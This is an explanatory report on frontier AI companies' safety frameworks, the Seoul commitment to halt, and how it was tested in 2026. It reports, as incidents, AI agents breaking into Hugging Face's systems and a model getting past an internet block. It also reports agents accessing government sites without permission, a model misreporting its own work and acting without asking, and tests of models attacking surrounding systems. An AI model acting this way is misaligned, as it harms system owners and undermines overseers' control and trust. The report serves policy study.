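The example changes again if a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards, which alone poses a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The company's safeguards still achieve only 80 per cent, and the formula gives the same answer because R and T have not changed. But the company might argue that extremists will use the rival's model anyway, so its own release would add perhaps 1 in 50,000 to the existing risk. If its framework has a marginal-risk clause, the company can compare that smaller figure with the threshold and go ahead with the release.

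*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six signatories had adopted provisions of this kind by October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six adopted or broadened them after signing in Seoul. Anthropic's 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision.

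Meta and OpenAI account for rivals' models in quite different ways. Meta does so in its threshold. A model reaches Meta's critical level only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so a model would probably never reach it once a rival's comparable model was available. OpenAI keeps its thresholds but may lower the safeguards it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

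The evidence for Amazon is weaker. Its framework compares a model with "publicly available research or existing tools", and gives internet search as the example. Williams and colleagues include Amazon because "existing tools" might cover other companies' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

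The companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a careful company that withholds its own loses customers and prevents little harm. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Williams and colleagues accept that comparing a model with a baseline is often sensible, but they doubt that companies can reliably use a competitor's model as the baseline. A company would need to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and rivals do not publish all of this. For misuse, the comparison also holds only if extremists know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

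The argument hardly works for other dangers. If a model gives harmful advice to suicidal users, the harm grows with the number of people who use such models. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the danger. If the catastrophe in the invented example were the model escaping control, the rival's model would be no substitute for the company's, and a release would add the full 1 in 5,000 risk.

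Small additions to risk also accumulate. If ten companies each release a model that adds 1 in 50,000, together they add 1 in 5,000, which is twice the threshold, although no company exceeds it alone. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

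A marginal-risk clause is easier to reconcile with commitment IV if it is part of the threshold from the start. Signatories may define thresholds by "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that the models already on the market are such a factor. A threshold written that way, like Meta's, is difficult to fault on the wording. OpenAI's clause, which allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, is harder to defend. The company's model would then pose more risk than before while the threshold stayed the same, and commitment IV has no exception for what competitors do.

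### Can the halt commitment "evolve"?

A company in that position could cite the signatories' statement that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons. It is unclear whether this allows a company to give up the halt commitment itself.

The words in brackets favour the company. Paragraph IV is one of paragraphs I to VIII, so the halt commitment is arguably one of the approaches that may evolve. Only the outcomes stay fixed, and the first of these is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company could claim to manage risks effectively without promising to stop. The signatories did not exempt the halt commitment from the sentence, and they set no standard for the reasons a company has to give.

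On the other side, "evolve" is an odd word for giving something up. The sentence also links change to the state of the science, so a better test or a new safeguard would justify revising an approach, but a competitor's release would not. If a company could drop the halt commitment whenever it became inconvenient, the promise would bind only companies that wanted to stop anyway. A reading that leaves a promise with so little content is normally a last resort.

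Statements made at the time mostly support this narrower reading. The British government presented the promise not to develop or deploy as one of the main results of the summit, without mentioning that a company could withdraw it. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", which suggests adjusting the promise rather than abandoning it.

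The narrower reading is probably better. It lets a company change how it measures risk, where it sets its thresholds and which safeguards it counts, but requires a scientific reason for giving up the halt altogether. Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for dropping its pause commitment in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

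The narrower reading still protects less than it appears to, because the company in the example could raise T from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, publish its reasons, and release the model without breaking its commitment to halt. The signatories did not agree on a notice period, so the company could announce the new threshold and the new model on the same day.

A commitment can be worth relying on even if the company that made it is free to withdraw. A tenant who can give notice has still agreed to pay the rent, and the landlord can rely on that because leaving takes time and trouble. Under the Seoul text, a company can withdraw immediately, so the strength of its promise depends on how much trouble it gets into when it announces that it is withdrawing. A commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* therefore goes a little too far in arguing that a company has not committed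 to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

### How the frameworks carried the promise over

By December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. These were not the same companies:

| Companies | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|
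| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Yes | No |
| Magic, Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No |

Of the twenty signatories, eight had no framework in METR's list, and only six had a framework that included both the commitment not to develop and the commitment not to deploy.

Microsoft came closest to the wording of commitment IV. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices are sufficient. G42 restricts deployment if it cannot protect the model against misuse, and pauses further development if it cannot protect the model against theft. Anthropic's version 2.2, since replaced, was the most drastic, because as a last resort the company would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights.

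Other companies' frameworks allow exceptions that commitment IV does not. Google DeepMind's lets the company accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Commitment IV requires the residual risk to be below the threshold however great the benefits. Meta pauses when a model reaches the critical level and investigates whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again.

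Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly each company committed to pausing development when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 per cent, and the other eight 25 per cent or less. Each of the four lost marks for a different reason. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic used weaker language about deployment than about training. Meta would stop only for a model that "uniquely" enables a threat. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

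These scores are only a rough guide to how well the companies carried over commitment IV. Microsoft and G42 are among the eight companies at the bottom, although both plainly promised to pause. xAI scored at least twice as high, although the sentence it wrote doesn't oblige it to do anything. The researchers themselves describe xAI's commitment as heavily hedged.

Two of their other criteria correspond fairly well to the earlier steps of commitment IV, and the results differ sharply:

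| Step in commitment IV | What Stelling and colleagues scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set out a process | Rules for deciding whether to go ahead, including who decides | Ten of twelve at 50 per cent or more |
| Proceed only if residual risk stays below the threshold | Reasons to believe that the required safeguards achieve this | Google DeepMind highest at 50 per cent; six at 10 per cent or less |
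| Halt if it does not | A policy of putting development on hold | Four at 50 per cent; eight at 25 per cent or less |

Most companies have written down who decides whether to go ahead, but few have explained why their safeguards would be enough or bound themselves to stop if they are not. OpenAI scored 75 per cent for its rules on going ahead, and those rules let its chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accept whatever risk remains.

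## What companies did when the commitment was tested

For its first two years, the halt commitment required little of the companies that had made it. In April 2025, OpenAI still wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so it could promise to stop without giving anything up.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, before it had faced that decision with any model. In August, OpenAI announced that a model might have reached the company's highest threshold. Several other stops followed before the end of the year. A stop is good evidence for commitment IV only if a threshold set in advance caused it. Its value as evidence also depends on who made the judgement and what the company did next.

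### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language, but the company kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to society comes from all AI developers together. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

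The argument depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose a careless developer's model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a careful developer's model adds 1 in 5,000. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 1.2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Continuing is safer only if the company's research, example or lobbying cuts the careless developer's risk by more than a fifth. Anthropic may have that much influence, since eleven other companies adopted frameworks after it published the first one. But Anthropic gave no estimate of its influence in the policy, and any company is a poor judge of how much the world needs it to keep developing models.

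Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the new version for GovAI, give a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Every signatory that sets its own thresholds has the same incentive, and commitment IV does not remove it.

For each capability threshold, a table in the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic expects to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including people backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly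 more likely to cause a catastrophe by using it. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its critical development work, systematically check how its models behave, and publish reports on the results. It could do all of that and still have a model that is too dangerous, and it acknowledged that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

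Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

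Neither promise covers a careless competitor that is close behind, the situation that worried Anthropic. Anthropic's obligation is therefore still conditional, but it now depends on what its rivals are doing as well as how dangerous its own model is.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it credibly signals that the danger is serious. They doubted that people would react the same way if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptably high and went ahead anyway. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

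On the other side, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They preferred an open change to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. They also valued the new requirements that Anthropic publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, produce a Risk Report explaining why it is going ahead. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

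Some less forgiving critics complained that Anthropic had never corrected people who believed its promise to pause was binding, and said they would trust its next promises less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the commitment to pause "implied", while others argue that it was stronger. Williams and Freund also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasoned, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

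Their defence of honesty is persuasive as advice to Anthropic, but it weakens confidence in the Seoul commitments. If Anthropic, which invented safety frameworks, would not have kept a promise to pause, there is little reason to expect the companies that copied the idea to keep one.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with commitment IV, which has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic wrote there of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It could appeal to the commitments' sentence that lets approaches "evolve", although competition is a weak reason under that sentence. It could also argue that the levels in its table show where stronger safeguards become desirable, and that none is a threshold of intolerable risk. But then it would have no such thresholds and would breach commitment II instead.

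The body of version 3.0 does not mention the Seoul commitments, so Anthropic neither withdrew its Seoul promise there nor explained how the new policy fits with it.

### OpenAI's Astra reaches the highest threshold

OpenAI's framework explicitly covers the situation that arose six months later. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

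The rule became relevant just after a serious incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

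Astra had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed development because of its own model's capabilities.

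In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving the Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

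On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI should have stopped development completely until it had a Critical standard. Its framework included security controls only for the High level, one step below, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it still described a revision as future work. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it set out the safeguards in a blog post and did not mention a new version of the framework.

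OpenAI has two answers. The rule arguably did not apply before 1 September, because until then Astra had only possibly reached the threshold. The rule also ends the halt once the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it can do quickly on paper. A separate provision requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so the company cannot continue just by writing them down. Still, the explicit halt is narrower than commitment IV, which requires a company to stop for as long as it cannot actually bring the risk below the threshold.

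In practice, OpenAI behaved better than the first answer suggests. It acted on the possibility of a breach, and from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that its monitoring systems added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models they monitored.

The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was strong. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark based on 20 recently disclosed ones.

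The evidence that the safeguards were adequate is harder to judge. When testers tried to get the models to ignore their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other defences, such as filters and account monitoring, would have to catch the remaining one request in about twelve. In another test, OpenAI tried to induce the models to attack the surrounding systems when a task was too difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra in none.

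OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's remaining risk was low enough for release. Two days later, it released the model first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the model's advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

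OpenAI made all these judgements itself, although its board can reverse a decision by the chief executive. The company also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but gave none of them a veto.

This stop fits the Seoul text better than any other in 2026. OpenAI had set the threshold well in advance, announced that a model might have reached it, slowed down, and released the model only after judging the residual risk acceptable. This was the second step of commitment IV. OpenAI did not reach the third step, never building or releasing the model at all, because it decided within four weeks that its safeguards were good enough.

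It is unclear how much of this was due to the Seoul commitments. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, five months before it signed the commitments, and did not mention them in any of its three posts about Astra in August and September. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a reason to slow down even without a threshold. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the threshold, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

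### Stops that no published threshold caused

Most of the other stops in 2026 had little to do with published thresholds. The table lists the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, and in each case the company itself decided when to stop.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Stated reason | Published threshold? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | Not as the main reason | More isolation and monitoring |
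| OpenAI, August | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | Yes | Restricted release in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got past an internet block | No | Training without live internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | No | Plans to train the same base model further |
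| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Higher internal safety standards | None named | New start planned for January |

The September pause began after a research model exploited a misconfigured network setting on 20 September and gained limited internet access. The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI's later account, as relayed by the Chinese technology site ITHome. The model used its access to query a public chatbot. This was far from catastrophic, and the Seoul commitments did not oblige OpenAI to pause over it. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

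A separate case involved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose predecessor OpenAI had presented as its most aligned model yet, meaning the one most likely to do what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the new model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking, sometimes using outside tools even if they might be unsafe.

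OpenAI could have made this decision under its framework, which requires safeguards against a misaligned model when its capabilities are dangerous enough. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who had described both problems to the newspaper, explained the decision more loosely in a statement, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "normal course". OpenAI had published no level of deception at which it would withhold a model. The decision was partly a choice not to sell a disappointing product, which a company can make without any safety commitment.

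Anthropic's delay is the most surprising, because nine months earlier the company had given up its promise to pause. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) adds that the delay may run past January if progress is too slow. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successor.

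A delay like this could fall under the first promise in Anthropic's appendix if the company believed it was well ahead. Neither report gives this reason or mentions a capability threshold.

These stops weaken Anthropic's argument from February only slightly. OpenAI paused alone, and later wrote that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Anthropic then delayed its own training without waiting for a common rule. So developers can slow down unilaterally. But Anthropic's argument was about a pause long enough to lose its place at the frontier, which nobody has tried. Amodei considered even six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

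The incidents also changed how OpenAI decides whether to continue training a model or give more people access to it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to use by employees and another before its public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

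Commitment IV lets a company continue until a model reaches a threshold, whereas a review of this kind requires a positive argument for continuing at all, and so also covers dangers for which nobody has set a threshold. If OpenAI applies its reviews strictly, it will do more than it promised in Seoul. It will still be reviewing itself, although it agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

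### Models released before their safety reports

Nearly everything outsiders know about these stops comes from the companies that made them. Two disputes in 2025 showed that this information can arrive late.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments, TIME reported. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

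The parliamentarians had a better case on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. The signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to be open about how they assess risk, but the only deadline they accepted was for publishing the framework. A report published weeks after a model's release therefore arguably still meets the wording. But by then people are already using the model, and outsiders can no longer object before its release. The letter did not show that Google had crossed a threshold or ignored one, so it has no direct bearing on the halt commitment.

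xAI's case is closer to it. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests and limitations, and researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. The card followed about six weeks later, in August. Grok 4 was also the model that exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, as Stelling and colleagues noted. At the moment when a draft threshold might have held up a release, outsiders had no official test results to compare with it.

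Selective disclosure also limits what outsiders can conclude about the companies that announced no stops. A signatory might have abandoned a model in 2025 after failing to make it safe, and kept quiet to avoid alarming investors or telling competitors what it had found. Another might have passed a threshold and carried on. Outsiders could not tell either company from one that never had a dangerous model. The public record is also skewed towards OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most, and towards stops that companies are willing to disclose.

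The companies' own policies would not necessarily reveal the missing cases. OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decisions "for major deployments". Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover its public models and any models it uses internally that pose significant additional risks. A model abandoned during training could fall outside either company's promise, even if commitment IV required the company to abandon it.

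## How adherence is checked and what has become law

If a company releases a model above its own threshold, outsiders may never learn of it unless somebody has the right to inspect the company. Neither the G7 nor the Seoul signatories gave anyone that right. However, in the preamble to the Hiroshima Code, the G7 promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable, and encouraged these organisations to set up ways of assessing themselves.

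### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 asked the OECD to find those tools. The OECD developed a questionnaire, piloted it in the summer of 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The questionnaire had 39 open questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation finds risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The reports had no length limit and ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about their practices as a whole, ten combined that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Several organisations marked some questions as not applicable.

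Bogen and colleagues found that this freedom let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. A customer comparing how thoroughly two developers test whether their models could help with weapons may find that one report describes a general policy and the other describes a single model.

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the rules of its pilot for a second version, it confirms that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may ask for supporting information, which it does not publish, but the organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended stronger verification. The second version came out in May with a simpler format for small companies, separate questions for developers and deployers, and coverage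 of AI agents. In November the OECD still warned readers that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations send in.

The OECD's only sanction is to remove a company from its list, and one ground for removal under the pilot's rules is a gap of more than a year between reports. Amazon's only report was thirteen months old at the end of November 2026, although Amazon was one of the companies that had pledged in May to file a new one.

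### Who checks the Seoul signatories

Seoul commitments VI to VIII deal with accountability. The governance measures promised in commitment VI are all internal to the companies. In AGORA's reproduction, the heading above commitment VI describes the companies as "accountable" without specifying to whom.

Under commitment VII, a company may withhold details from the public if they are dangerous or commercially sensitive. It "should still share" them with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

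A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American and none is British, so the British government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, is not the home government of any signatory. (Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory is Google.) A company can still choose to trust Britain with confidential details. If every company shared these details only with its home government, they would be divided among six governments, and China would hold those of the three Chinese companies. The signatories did not provide for anyone to combine the information.

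Commitment VIII is the weakest of the three. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company can fulfill it by saying that no outsiders help assess its risks or its framework.

No government appears to have published a review of the signatories. In July 2025, a month before sixty parliamentarians wrote their open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the British government was asked in a parliamentary question for its assessment of Google's compliance in the case of that model. In her reply, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark gave no assessment. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that its AI Security Institute had ongoing discussions with developers about their frameworks. A second question that day was about what the government was doing to make sure that all the signatories honoured their commitments.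 Her answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), began in almost the same words.

The institute may well know a good deal from those discussions, but Parliament was still asking basic questions a year later. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

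For now, the checking falls to nonprofits such as METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project, which work mostly from what companies choose to publish.

Official monitoring is stronger under Hiroshima than under Seoul. For the Code, the OECD asks organisations standard questions, expects new answers every year and publishes them in one place. But only six of the Seoul signatories have filed reports, and an unverified answer is only slightly better evidence than a company's own website. The Seoul frameworks also make it easier for critics to identify failures, because they can check whether a company has crossed a threshold it published. Wang and colleagues concluded from their study of the White House commitments that companies should proactively disclose how they keep each promise, in a form that others can verify. The OECD's scheme partly achieves proactive disclosure for the Code, but neither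 text provides for disclosure that others can verify.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

One way to fill the gap is a third-party compliance review, in which a company lets an independent organisation examine whether it is following its own safety framework. Banks and airlines have long had similar reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe how such reviews might work for AI in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

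They describe four kinds of evidence, each closer than the last to what happens in the company. Suppose a framework requires tests before every release and approval from a safety committee. An organisation chart shows that the committee exists. Internal reports show that it met and approved the release. Staff interviews might reveal that its members received the test results an hour before the meeting. Technical records might show that the testers had examined an earlier version of the model.

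Few organisations are well equipped to do all of this. The large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but have little experience with frontier AI. METR and similar groups know the models but had never conducted such a review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. The researchers therefore suggest combining the two. They also warn that a reviewer may go easy on a client it wants to keep, that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation, and that giving outsiders access to secrets increases the risk of leaks. However, people tend to do their work better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an auditor what they have not told their managers.

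The effect of a review depends largely on what the company does afterwards. At a minimum, the company announces that the review took place and changes nothing. In more ambitious versions, it delays certain steps until it complies in the areas that matter most.

By mid-2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews, while OpenAI had promised only outside audits of its security controls. Anthropic retained its promise when it rewrote its policy in 2026. According to GovAI, a third party checks once a year whether the company has complied with its main *procedural* commitments. This reviewer could establish that a Risk Report came out on time, but not necessarily that its conclusions were right. An outsider reviews the report itself only if Anthropic has a very capable model and judges that it has removed a significant amount from the published version. Williams and Freund write that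 in most cases the company will be assessing its own work.

A company can also comply with an inadequate framework. An inspector can read the ferry's logbook and confirm that the crew stayed in port whenever the waves were above three metres, but the logbook doesn't show whether the ferry is safe in waves of 2.9 metres. Likewise, an AI company could score 8 per cent in SaferAI's assessment of what its framework contains and still pass a compliance review.

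A company with looser commitments may pass a review more easily, because it has less to violate. Homewood and colleagues worry that a review of very vague commitments would become a box-ticking exercise. Under Anthropic's old policy, a reviewer could clearly check whether the company had the required safeguards before it proceeded. Since February 2026, the policy has allowed Anthropic to proceed without some of those safeguards, and a reviewer would have no breach to report if it did.

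### What the EU, California and New York made compulsory

Compliance reviews are voluntary too. The EU, California and New York have each turned some of the companies' Seoul promises into rules with penalties. The table shows where the three main additions to the Hiroshima Code (publishing a safety framework, setting thresholds and halting) stood in December 2026.

| | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
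|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | To the regulator; a public summary only where needed | Yes | Yes |
| Set thresholds | Yes, chosen by the developer | Yes, chosen by the developer | Yes, chosen by the developer |
| Halt | Yes, if the risk is not acceptable | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
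| Dates | Rules apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU went furthest on halting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they do this by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Those that don't sign have to show it in some other way.

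Under the code's fourth commitment, a developer specifies in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, then uses that to decide "whether or not to proceed with the development, the making available on the market", or the use of the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead, if necessary by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model. This is very close to Seoul's commitment IV, but it also covers models already in use, for which the Seoul signatories made no clear promise.

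As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the developer still chooses the acceptable level, which is T in the earlier formula. The developer also makes the first estimate of R, but regulators can now challenge its judgement. The developer gives its framework to the EU's AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

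The public may see less under the EU code than under the Seoul commitments. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU code but had published no full framework by June 2026. It may have given the AI Office one that the public has not seen.

California took nearly the opposite approach, with full publication and no rule on when to stop. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. But releasing a model after finding its safeguards inadequate would not by itself break the law.

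Companies covered by California's SB 53 must "comply with" the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks a promise to halt might break the law. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause" if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. If a company includes that sentence in its SB 53 framework and then carries on without sufficiently mitigating the risk, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. California therefore enforces a halt commitment only against companies that have chosen to make one. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, which matters because many frameworks are vague.

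The fine is also small. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

Two other parts of SB 53 resemble promises made in Seoul. The signatories said they would publicly explain any change in their approach. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Neither text requires advance notice. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is a firmer version of the confidential disclosure in commitment VII, although the summaries go to a state rather than the home government.

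A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so it can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the law may not cover. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

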